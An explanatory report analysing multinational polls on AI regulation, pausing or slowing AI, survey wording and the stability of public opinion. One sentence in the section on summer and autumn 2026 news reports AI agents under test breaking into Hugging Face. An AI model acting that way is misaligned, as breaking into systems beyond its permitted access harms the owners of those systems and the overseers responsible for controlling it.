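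The main result is that 72% favoured laws on AI, up from 62% in a survey two years earlier. Sippy and colleagues report that respondents were shown eight measures and ticked any that would make them "more comfortable" with AI technologies being used. One was a set of laws that would ban some uses of technology and give guidance on every use of AI. A person who wants AI stopped altogether might leave this blank because no law would make them comfortable. People also tend to skip items in a long list that they would support if asked about each in turn. The 72% may well understate support for laws, and the result makes it unlikely that ordinary online polls find majorities for regulation only because of who joins their panels.

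The list also included regular evaluation of AI to make sure it does not discriminate against particular groups. This is a kind of testing, but a system could pass it and still be able to help someone build a weapon. Over half of respondents on both the left and the right ticked another item, assurance that a government regulator had found the AI acceptable. Support for laws was also high, at 76% on the left and 70% on the right.

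NatCen reports that 58% thought an independent regulator should be responsible for making sure that people use AI safely. This looks far lower than the 86% of Australians who wanted a new regulator, but the Australian question was about creating a government body, whereas NatCen's was about who should be responsible for safety. NatCen's respondents aged 18 to 44 leaned towards oversight by companies, and those aged 55 and over towards the government or an independent regulator. People who agree that AI needs testing may therefore still disagree about who should do it.

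Neither account of the British survey mentions a question on the pace of AI or on a pause, so this sample cannot show whether slowing is as popular as regulation. The opening questions in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an academic study, cover the risks of AI, how predictable its consequences are, whether it needs regulation and whether countries should work together, but not the speed of its development.

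The British results give one reason to think that fewer people want both rules and a slowdown than the Australian pause question suggests. Sippy and colleagues found that people with basic digital skills had about 70% higher odds of ticking laws and regulations than people without them, after adjusting for income, age, education, ethnicity and political views. In the Safe AI Campaign's Australian survey, 80% of people who did not use AI complained about its speed, compared with 52% of those who did. If both patterns hold within one country, the people keenest on laws and the people keenest on slowing are partly different groups. But people with digital skills may tick more boxes in any online list, which would make them look keener on laws than they are.

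## Whether support for slowing is similar across countries

Comparing countries fairly requires asking people in each one the same question at about the same time. Public First did this for the news organisation Politico on 13–15 September 2026, when it surveyed more than 2,000 adults online in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States.

### Six countries in one week

Depending on the country, 45.1% to 50.8% of respondents chose the view that AI had gone far enough and that developers should hold back to reduce the risks. Between 30.6% and 39.8% chose the alternative, that work on more powerful models should continue because of the benefits they could bring to humanity.

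Press reports disagree about whether "holding back" meant pausing AI development or slowing it. Молотов (2026), in *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, writes that these respondents wanted a pause. Vesti.az, an Azerbaijani site, gives the same percentages but writes that they wanted a slowdown. Levy (2026), in the French article *IA avancée*, writes that they wanted to suspend development of the most advanced models, which supports "pause". But Молотов's headline says people want to put the brakes on AI, so some journalists may not see much difference between pausing and slowing. The safest reading is that respondents supported either a pause or a slowdown.

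Pollsters have the same difficulty when they translate a questionnaire. If the French version used a word closer to "stop" and the German version one closer to "slow", respondents in the two countries would seem to disagree even if they held the same views.

Support for slowing was similar across the six countries, with only 5.7 points between the highest and the lowest. If opinion were identical in all six, samples of 2,000 per country would produce a spread of more than about 4.5 points in only one in twenty such polls. The countries therefore probably differ slightly, though weighting makes this less certain.

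Shared news may have made the six countries look more alike than usual. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI development was out of control, and by the middle of the month the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slower pace. Respondents in all six countries could have seen this coverage in the days before they answered.

The question also offered no option for safety rules, so someone who wanted companies to continue under strict testing had to choose between holding back, building more powerful models and giving no view. The poll therefore can't show whether people in some countries would prefer rules to a slowdown.

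### A lead without a majority

Holding back was the most popular answer, but it did not always have majority support. In Levy's figures for France, 48.3% of 2,094 adults wanted to suspend development of the most advanced models, 33.4% wanted it to continue, and 18.3% chose neither.

Suspension has majority support in France only when people who chose neither answer are excluded. Among the rest, 59% support it, but it would be wrong to present that figure as the share of the French public.

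Even the highest figure, 50.8%, is not a clear majority. Public First's stated margin of error was 2.2 points, so true support in that country could be just under half.

The margin for the *gap* between two answers is wider than the margin for either answer alone. When one more person chooses a pause, there is often one fewer who chooses to continue, and the gap then changes by two people instead of one. Suppose that 48% of a sample of 2,000 favour a pause and 35% favour continuing. The gap is 13 points, and the formula for comparing two answers from the same people gives

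1.96 × √((0.48 + 0.35 − 0.13²) / 2,000) ≈ 0.040, or about 4 points.

The gap is therefore 13 points, and the true figure is probably within 4 points of that. Applying the published margin of 2.2 points to the gap would make it seem much more precise than it is. The actual French gap was 14.9 points, with a margin of 3.8.

The published ranges imply that more people wanted to hold AI back than wanted more powerful models in all six countries. Even if the country with the lowest support for holding back (45.1%) also had the highest support for more powerful models (39.8%), the gap would be 5.3 points, which is larger than its margin of error of about 4 points. No country had a clear majority in favor of holding back.

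### The price of falling behind

In its six-country poll, Public First also asked whether people would accept their country falling behind for the sake of more responsible and safer AI. In France, 42.6% said they would and 40.2% said they would not, according to Levy. That gap is smaller than its margin of error, so the French were evenly split. In Britain and Canada, about 53% said they would.

This difference of about ten points is larger than any difference between countries on the first question. It suggests people in these countries have similar views on whether AI has gone far enough but disagree more about what they would give up to hold it back. The two French results are compatible, because an international pause would not put France behind other countries. At least 5% of French respondents wanted to suspend development but did not accept France falling behind.

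In Public First's 2024 poll, only 43% of Britons chose responsible development even if countries like China took the lead. The rise to 53% could mean that Britons have become more willing to accept falling behind for the sake of safety. It could also come from a change in wording, since the earlier question mentioned China and the later one, as Levy describes it, was about falling behind in general.

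### Two German polls in the same week

Germany provides a rough check on whether support depends more on the country or on the question. YouGov polled 2,161 eligible German voters on 11–14 September 2026 for a *Süddeutsche Zeitung* briefing on politics and technology. *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026) reports that 64% supported temporarily halting the development of especially powerful AI systems if experts had serious doubts about whether the risks could be controlled, while 20% opposed it and 17% didn't know.

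Public First polled Germans at almost the same time, and at most 50.8% chose to hold AI back. The two German results therefore differ by at least 13 points, more than twice the spread across Public First's six countries.

The condition about experts probably explains much of this difference. YouGov asked people to suppose that experts seriously doubted the risks could be controlled, a strong reason to pause that many respondents might not otherwise have believed. Public First's respondents had to decide that AI had already gone far enough. Its question also gave people a reason to continue, while YouGov's, as reported, gave only a reason to stop. Differences between the two companies' samples could also account for a few points.

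In Germany, the pause had broad support across parties, from 61% among voters for the far-right AfD to 72% among Green voters, with the conservative CDU/CSU at 63%. In France, 55.8% of voters for the left-wing New Popular Front wanted a suspension, compared with 50.6% for the centrist Ensemble and 48.4% for the far-right National Rally. Support was higher on the left in both countries, but by only 11 points in Germany and 7 in France.

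Support for a pause tended to rise with age in Germany, but in France it was highest among people aged 18 to 24, at 55.3%, though only 4.8% of that group never used AI. Spain was the only one of the six countries where fewer than a third of adults rarely or never used AI, yet at least 45.1% of Spaniards wanted to hold AI back. The French and Spanish results fit poorly with the view of Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, who saw the six-country results as a familiar technology panic in which people feared AI before they had much experience of it.

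A gap between men and women appears more consistently. In France, 50.3% of men and 31% of women refused to let the country fall behind for the sake of safer AI. In Germany, 24% of men and 16% of women opposed a pause. Men were also more positive than women about AI in all nine countries Mandate surveyed (Dessewffy, 2026, *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*).

### Regulation first in seven EU countries

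Countries differed more when YouGov asked about regulation in autumn 2025. It asked people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain which of two statements was closer to their view. One was that effective government regulation should come first, even at the cost of slower AI development. The other was that it is more important to let new technology such as AI "be developed freely", "even if this means that the industry is less regulated".

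*Europeans are embracing AI, but still want tighter regulations*, by Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz, reports that a majority in all seven countries chose regulation. The share ranged from 55% to 73%, with the highest in Spain. Between 11% and 20% chose free development.

The question is fairly balanced, since both statements included a drawback. But like the King's College London question in Britain, it measures whether people would tolerate slower AI, not whether they want it. The word "effective" also makes regulation more attractive.

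YouGov (2025) published detailed results for Germany, where it interviewed 1,001 adults between 23 September and 1 October. Of these, 59% supported regulation, 19% supported free development, and 22% didn't know.

Women were slightly less likely than men to choose regulation (56% against 62%), which seems to contradict the other polls, but more of them answered "don't know" (30% against 14%). Among people who gave an opinion, about 81% of women and 72% of men chose regulation. Comparisons between countries can mislead in the same way, because a country with many undecided people will show low support for every answer.

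Green and AfD voters in Germany differed more on this question than the seven countries did. 76% of Green voters put regulation first, compared with 52% of AfD voters, a gap of 24 points. The sample included only about 100 Green voters and 170 AfD voters, so the true gap could be between about 13 and 35 points.

French respondents were less decided when they could choose a compromise. In June 2026 the pollster Elabe surveyed 1,503 French adults for the Hauts-de-France regional government. Xinhua's *Près de deux Français sur trois utilisent des outils d'IA (Sondage)* (2026) reports that 46% wanted strong regulation even if it slowed innovation, while 43% preferred to balance rules with innovation. In YouGov's survey, which offered no compromise, at least 55% of French respondents chose regulation. The French may be somewhat more willing than Australians to accept slower innovation. Only 36%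 of Australians chose strict rules in a similar question from the Safe AI Campaign, but the two questions were worded differently.

### Technology in general and AI in particular

The widest differences between countries come from a question that didn't mention AI. *European Tech Insights* (2025), from Spain's IE University, asked people in ten European countries whether technological change in Europe was happening too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Overall, 32.7% answered too fast, 47.4% about right and 19.9% too slow.

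More than 40% in Spain and the United Kingdom thought change was too fast. In Germany 18% did, while 42% thought it was too slow. These answers seem to be a poor guide to opinion on slowing AI. They would make Germans the least likely in Europe to want a slowdown, but in the same year 59% of Germans put effective regulation of AI ahead of its free development, and a year later 64% supported a conditional pause.

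These answers are easier to reconcile if Germans were thinking of something other than frontier AI when IE University asked about technology. The question was about change in Europe, so respondents may have thought of slow internet connections, paper forms at the town hall or European companies falling behind American and Chinese ones. Someone with those concerns could still want frontier AI development to slow down.

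What a question asks about could affect other comparisons too. AP-NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (also reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), almost twice the European figure for technological change. Some of the difference may be between Americans and Europeans, or between 2025 and 2026, but some may arise because "technology" also includes solar panels and better phones, which few people want to slow down.

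IE University also found that 42% of Europeans put safety and resilience first among Europe's technological goals, compared with 22% who chose competitiveness. This is not clear evidence of support for slowing AI, because "safety" in the questionnaire meant protection from geopolitical threats. A respondent worried about Russia might have chosen that goal while wanting Europe to develop military AI faster.

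### Evidence from outside Europe

Other international surveys cover more countries, but their questions are about oversight rather than slowing AI development. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) describes an online survey of 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on automated systems and public values, carried out the survey in April 2025, when several governments were trying to loosen AI rules.

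In all six countries, people thought that protecting human rights should be the main purpose of AI regulation. They opposed letting technology companies develop AI without government restrictions, and they wanted governments to decide when AI was safe. They also thought that only high-risk systems should be regulated. That view is compatible with tight limits on frontier AI, but not with the broad restrictions on "AI development" that some pause questions imply.

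AlgoSoc does not report a question about the pace of AI development. Protecting innovation was a more popular aim in Japan, South Africa and the United States than in the other three countries, but this is weak evidence that people there want faster AI development. Respondents could choose three aims, so someone might have picked innovation alongside national security and human rights.

The survey measured views on regulation by asking how much people agreed with a series of statements. This makes comparisons between countries less reliable, because acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, is stronger in some cultures than in others. A Brazilian and a Japanese respondent with the same opinion might report different levels of agreement.

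*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a survey conducted in eleven countries in spring 2024. A majority in every country wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, with support ranging from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. When the survey presented different scenarios for AI at work, demand for strict rules was highest when companies cut jobs without making extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. For many respondents, regulation was partly about who gains and who loses from AI, which a slowdown would not settle.

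The table compares how far countries differed on four questions.

| What people wanted or believed | Source | Countries | Lowest | Highest | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has gone far enough and should pause or slow down | Public First, September 2026 | 6 | 45.1% | 50.8% | 5.7 |
| Effective regulation matters more, even if AI slows | YouGov, autumn 2025 | 7 | 55% | 73% | 18 |
| An independent authority should oversee generative AI | Sacchi and Buzzelli, spring 2024 | 11 | About 60% | Over 80% | Over 20 |
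| Technological change in Europe is too fast | IE University, 2025 | 10 | 18% | 45.8% | 28 |

Surveys of more countries tend to find wider spreads because they are more likely to include an unusual country, but this cannot be the whole explanation. Public First and IE University both polled Britain, Germany and Spain. The share who thought technological change was too fast was at least 22 points higher in Britain and Spain than in Germany, but the three countries were within six points of each other on holding AI back. How much countries seem to disagree therefore depends heavily on the question.

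The polling has large gaps outside Europe and North America. Public First's poll has a Canadian result on pausing or slowing AI, and YouGov's has a Dutch result on regulation that might slow it. None of these international surveys has a result on pausing AI or on the pace of its development for New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India or China. Pollsters in those countries may have asked such questions in national surveys, which English-language collections are likely to miss. The gap for China matters most to the policy debate, because treaty campaigners and their critics both make claims about what China would accept.

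### Why mood is a poor guide

Surveys of how people feel about AI are an imperfect substitute for questions about its pace, but they cover far more countries and show real differences between them. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In 25 of them, most adults who had heard of AI thought it would improve their daily lives.

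Pew's results seem gloomier. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States, along with an American sample. It covered awareness of AI, concern or excitement about it, and trust in those who might regulate it. In no country were more than 30% of people more excited than concerned, according to Futurism, and concern was most common in the United States, Italy, Australia and Brazil.

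The two surveys' results differ partly because Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited. Someone with mixed feelings could choose that answer in Pew's survey and still tell Gallup that their feelings were positive on the whole. The interview method may also matter. Pew interviewed people by phone in richer countries such as Japan and Canada but in person in India and several other countries, and respondents may have been more polite about a new technology when speaking face to face. In some countries, few people had heard much about AI.

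Even a perfect measure of how people feel about AI would not show how fast they want it developed. A doctor who is excited about AI in medicine may still want companies to slow down so that hospitals can check each new system. A factory owner may dread AI but want their country to develop it quickly because they fear foreign competitors more.

The surveys that measured both show that optimism about AI can coexist with support for controls on it. Spaniards were the most positive of the seven EU publics about AI's effect on society, with 50% expecting it to be good, and the most likely to put regulation first. In Germany, the technology industry association Bitkom found that most people saw AI more as an opportunity than a risk. Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026) also reports that 92% wanted an emergency off switch for all AI systems and almost half feared that AI could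 wipe out humanity.

People in Spain and three English-speaking countries are about equally likely to want AI held back, despite different views of its benefits and risks. This suggests that general attitudes to AI don't determine views on its pace. In August 2025, YouGov found that only 25–28% of people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States thought AI's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 49% in Spain. A year later, Public First found that support for holding AI back differed by at most 5.7 points among Britain, Canada, the United States and Spain. Spaniards were also less likely than most of the others to see a serious risk of human extinction from AI, according to *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* (Loupia, 2026).

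Changes in mood are just as hard to interpret, because growing optimism about AI doesn't necessarily mean that the public would oppose a slowdown. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses Ipsos surveys to show that the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by nine points in China and twelve points in Germany between 2022 and 2025. Yet in 2026, almost two-thirds of German voters supported a pause if experts doubted that the risks could be controlled.

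## Whether these opinions are firm enough to last

Public First's six-country poll and YouGov's German poll both took place in a week of alarming news about AI, so some of the support they found for holding AI back may fade once the news passes. If the opinion is firm, people will give much the same answer months later, few will say they don't know, most will keep their answer when told what they would give up, and it will affect how some of them vote. These signs don't always appear together, since someone can tell pollsters for ten years that AI is moving too fast without it ever affecting their vote.

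### The news of summer and autumn 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development, should that ever become necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

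In September, Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). A few days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, as ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports. He told CBS News (2026) that the technology's exponential growth was a "warning sign". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported a voluntary slowdown.

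People who would dismiss a campaigner's warning may listen to a company chief who makes money from AI. They may also just be repeating that week's news, and their support could fade quickly. Public First started interviewing the day after Amodei's call, and YouGov's German fieldwork was already under way. Neither company has published an earlier result for the same question, so nobody can tell whether the support will last.

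### The missing comparison

No pollster outside the United States appears to have published a question about the pace of AI development, or about pausing it, that was asked in the same words before July 2026 and again after September. This is the biggest gap in the evidence on how firm these opinions are.

American polls offer a rough substitute. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in Pew's February survey (63%) as in AP-NORC's in late September (64%). The questions differed, so opinion could have changed by several points without showing up in these figures, though a large rise in concern about speed would be less likely to go unnoticed.

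Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI*, the full report of the UK AI Compass study, uses a December 2025 YouGov survey of 2,911 adults, in which 65% thought AI was developing too fast and 2% too slowly. Most of the British unease about speed therefore came before the break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings of September. Repeating the question now would show whether those events added to it.

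Diffusion describes the 85% of its respondents who wanted stronger laws as the latest sign of a years-long rise in support, from 62% to 72% in NatCen's surveys and then to 89% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll. Only the first two figures come from a repeated question. The other two come from questions with different wording, and treating all four as one series would show support falling from 89% to 85% at the end of 2025.

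### Worry has risen more than the wish to stop

Most of the new British polling in September was about worry and trust, and none of the polling described here measures support for a slowdown. On 10 September YouGov (2026) asked whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect, and on 25 September YouGov (2026) asked how confident people were that AI companies could control their models and prevent hackers from using them. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of warnings about AI's risks. In early October, Hale (2026) wrote in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants.

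The warnings may have increased people's worry, but it was already growing. In a preview of its Global Trends survey, Ipsos (2026) reports that 62% of British adults agreed with the statement "I fear that technological progress is destroying our lives", up seven points from 2025 and the highest figure since Ipsos first asked in 1997. Ipsos published the preview on 11 September, the day before Amodei's call, so the call cannot explain the rise. The figure has also doubled since 2013, long before most people had used a chatbot, which suggests much of this anxiety is about other technology, such as phones and social media.

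Ipsos also found that only 35% of Britons thought AI was having a positive impact on the world, down seven points from 2025, while 49% disagreed. Britons were more optimistic in 2024, when ITIF reported that they were more likely than not to expect AI to make things better for themselves, their careers and society. Part of the difference may be due to wording, since the 2024 question was about the future and Ipsos's was about the present.

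The table compares questions that pollsters have repeated. The first three concern speed or stopping, and the others concern worry or rules.

| What people thought | Country and source | Earlier | Later | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is being introduced too fast | Australia, Safe AI Campaign | 64% (August 2025) | 63% (January 2026) | −1 |
| Smarter-than-human AI should be banned | Britain, ControlAI | 60% (October 2023) | 60% (January 2025) | 0 |
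| AI development should be prevented | France, Cluster17 | 8% (April 2023) | 5% (February 2025) | −3 |
| AI creates more problems than it solves | Australia, Roy Morgan | 57% (August 2023) | 65% (October 2025) | +8 |
| Technological progress is destroying our lives | Britain, Ipsos | 55% (2025) | 62% (2026) | +7 |
| AI is having a positive impact on the world | Britain, Ipsos | 42% (2025) | 35% (2026) | −7 |
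| There should be laws on AI | Britain, NatCen | 62% (2022) | 72% (2024) | +10 |

Opinion on speed and stopping barely changed, while worry and the demand for laws rose by seven to ten points. The comparison is rough because the countries and dates differ and ControlAI changed its wording slightly. But it suggests that opinions on pace are fairly steady, and that growing worry doesn't automatically increase support for a slowdown.

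One reason may be that many people worry about losing their jobs, which a slowdown of frontier AI would not obviously prevent. Lancaster University's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*, a comment on British survey results from July 2026, says that one in three adults thought AI could put their job at risk, as did nearly half of those under 50. A pause in training new models would not help an office worker whose employer is replacing staff with existing software.

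### People without an answer

A modest share of people have no view on questions about controlling AI. In Diffusion's survey, 11% were unsure whether the government should have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems or should trust companies to manage safety voluntarily. In YouGov's German poll, 17% didn't know whether they supported a conditional pause. These shares are far lower than the 41–45% who were neutral or unsure about AI's merits in five of the countries Dessewffy wrote about. People who can't decide whether AI is good or bad may still want someone to be able to stop it.

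A low share of "don't know" answers is weak evidence that opinions are firm, since people may pick an answer just to get through the survey. Diffusion therefore also asked how strongly respondents held their view. Of all respondents, 44% strongly preferred giving the government powers over AI, 34% somewhat preferred it, and only 2% strongly preferred voluntary safety. Concern about AI was also more intense than excitement. By Diffusion's figures, about 38% of British adults were much more concerned than excited, and about 6% were much more excited than concerned.

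Opinions are much weaker on who should use these powers. In the same survey, 54% had no opinion of the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. Yet in January 2025, 74% of ControlAI's respondents had supported turning it into a regulator. Many of them were probably approving the idea of a regulator rather than this particular body. If a government proposed a real licensing scheme, support could depend on details most voters had never considered.

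### What people would give up

The polls that mention a trade-off give mixed results. In Public First's six-country poll, Britons and Canadians were more willing than the French to let their country fall behind for the sake of safer AI. A similar question in 2024 divided Britons within every party and demographic group, according to the Center for Data Innovation, so neither view was clearly tied to one party.

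Diffusion gave respondents six pairs of statements and asked which was closer to their view. The results suggest that support for caution depends on what kind of benefit people would give up. People chose government oversight of AI companies over voluntary safety by 78% to 10%, but the voluntary option offered them little except trust in the companies. They favoured restricting the use of copyrighted work in AI training by 70% to 17%, even though the other statement said AI companies needed such work to keep the UK competitive. When the pair concerned sharing anonymised health records to develop treatments, the cautious side led by only 48% to 41%.

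Competitiveness is abstract, while most families have someone who needs a treatment. If medical benefits also persuade people more than competitiveness does on the pace of AI, support for a pause would shrink once opponents could name a medicine it would delay. The comparison with health records is only suggestive, because they raise their own privacy questions.

Diffusion's partner, the Minderoo Foundation, also paid for the Australian survey of January 2026. Diffusion.Au writes in its summary of the British study that the public "isn't asking anyone to stop". This claim goes further than the data, because none of the six pairs of options included a pause, and in one pair 78% chose a government with the power to halt risky systems.

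In a June 2026 Deltapoll survey of 2,055 UK adults for King's College London and Responsible AI UK, 42% said they deliberately limited how much they used AI, including some who felt positive about it. This finding is unusual because it concerns what people already give up themselves rather than which policies they support. But most did so for privacy and security, and they can reverse that decision at any time, whereas a national pause would bind everyone.

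### AI and the vote

The evidence is weakest on voting. When Diffusion asked Britons which issues mattered most, 29% named the cost of living, 23% immigration, 17% the NHS and 11% jobs, while AI was in the low single digits. A party that ignored calls for a slowdown would therefore lose few votes directly over it.

Diffusion nevertheless argues that anxiety about AI is "reshaping the electoral map", on the grounds that people who had left Labour since the 2024 election were more concerned about AI than those who stayed, and more likely to say it was moving too fast. It adds that how much they distrust the government determines where they go, with the most distrustful moving to Reform UK, on the populist right, and the rest to the Greens.

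A correlation is weak support for this claim. People who give up on a governing party are often unhappy about many things, and they may dislike AI for the same reasons they dislike the government. Diffusion concedes that AI is not the only cause. Its regional figures also fit the theory badly. Reform gained most in Scotland (21 points), where 51% had no trust at all in the government's ability to control AI, but gained 11 points in the East Midlands, where 64% had no trust at all. To show that AI moved votes, a pollster would have to follow the same people over time, or at least ask those who switched why they switched.

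The more worried groups are politically active, which could give them influence beyond their numbers. Diffusion sorted its respondents into six groups by their attitudes to AI. In the two it considers most electorally volatile, 57% and 53% had signed a petition in the past year, and about a quarter had contacted their member of Parliament. In the most optimistic group, 45% had done nothing political. But the petitions may not have been about AI. Another anxious group, mostly people over 55, paid little attention to AI.

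AI could also influence votes through jobs. The ONS (2026), Britain's official statistics office, found that the share of adults in Great Britain who called employment an important issue rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026. Respondents could choose several issues, so these figures don't show how many would put employment first. A party that promised to protect jobs from AI might win some of these voters, but it could keep that promise through redundancy rules and retraining, without restricting frontier laboratories.

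AI regulation is not yet a partisan issue in Britain, where NatCen found broadly similar support for it on the left and the right. This helps keep opinion steady, because voters have no reason to change their view to match their party's. If one large party backed a pause and another attacked it as a threat to growth, some of their supporters would probably follow them, and the current agreement could end fairly quickly.

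### Half of Britons use AI every week

Many of the people who worry about AI also use it. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported in October 2026 that half of Britons used AI every week, and that their concerns about privacy and trust did not seem to put them off. In December 2025, YouGov had found that 34% used AI frequently and 37% never used it, while 75% were concerned that it could pose a threat to humanity.

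This use might weaken support for slowing AI. How people spend their time is often a better guide to their preferences than their answers to a pollster, and a person who relies on a chatbot for work may resist anything that delays the next one. Worry could also fade as more people use AI. A poll for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants Britain to lead in adopting AI, found a sharp divide between users and non-users, according to Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*.

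Diffusion suggests the opposite, that knowing about AI may make people *more* worried. Its own figures don't support the same claim about using AI. In the three groups where over 80% had used an AI tool, about 52% of people were concerned, once the groups are weighted by size, compared with about 84% in the three groups with less use. People who had used AI were also nearly three times as likely to be excited about it (31% against 11%). Neither comparison shows that using AI makes people less worried, because those who already liked it were more likely to try it.

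The other reading is that people can use today's products and still want stronger ones delayed. Diffusion's results show that many people do both. In its sample, 60% had used an AI tool and 65% thought AI was developing too fast, so at least 25% were in both groups, which is more than two in five users. One of the heavy-use groups was also among the most uneasy, and 75% of its members said the pace was too fast. Diffusion used views on pace to form these groups, so some of the difference between them was built in, but the overlap in the whole sample doesn't depend on the grouping.

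The second reading fits the evidence better so far. If using AI removed people's objections, another year of living with AI should have made Britons more positive, but Ipsos found them less positive. Weekly users also differ widely in how they use AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes would hardly notice a two-year delay in the next model, while a programmer might notice within weeks. Pollsters could distinguish these groups by asking weekly users whether they would accept today's models, without improvements, for a fixed period while researchers tested stronger ones.
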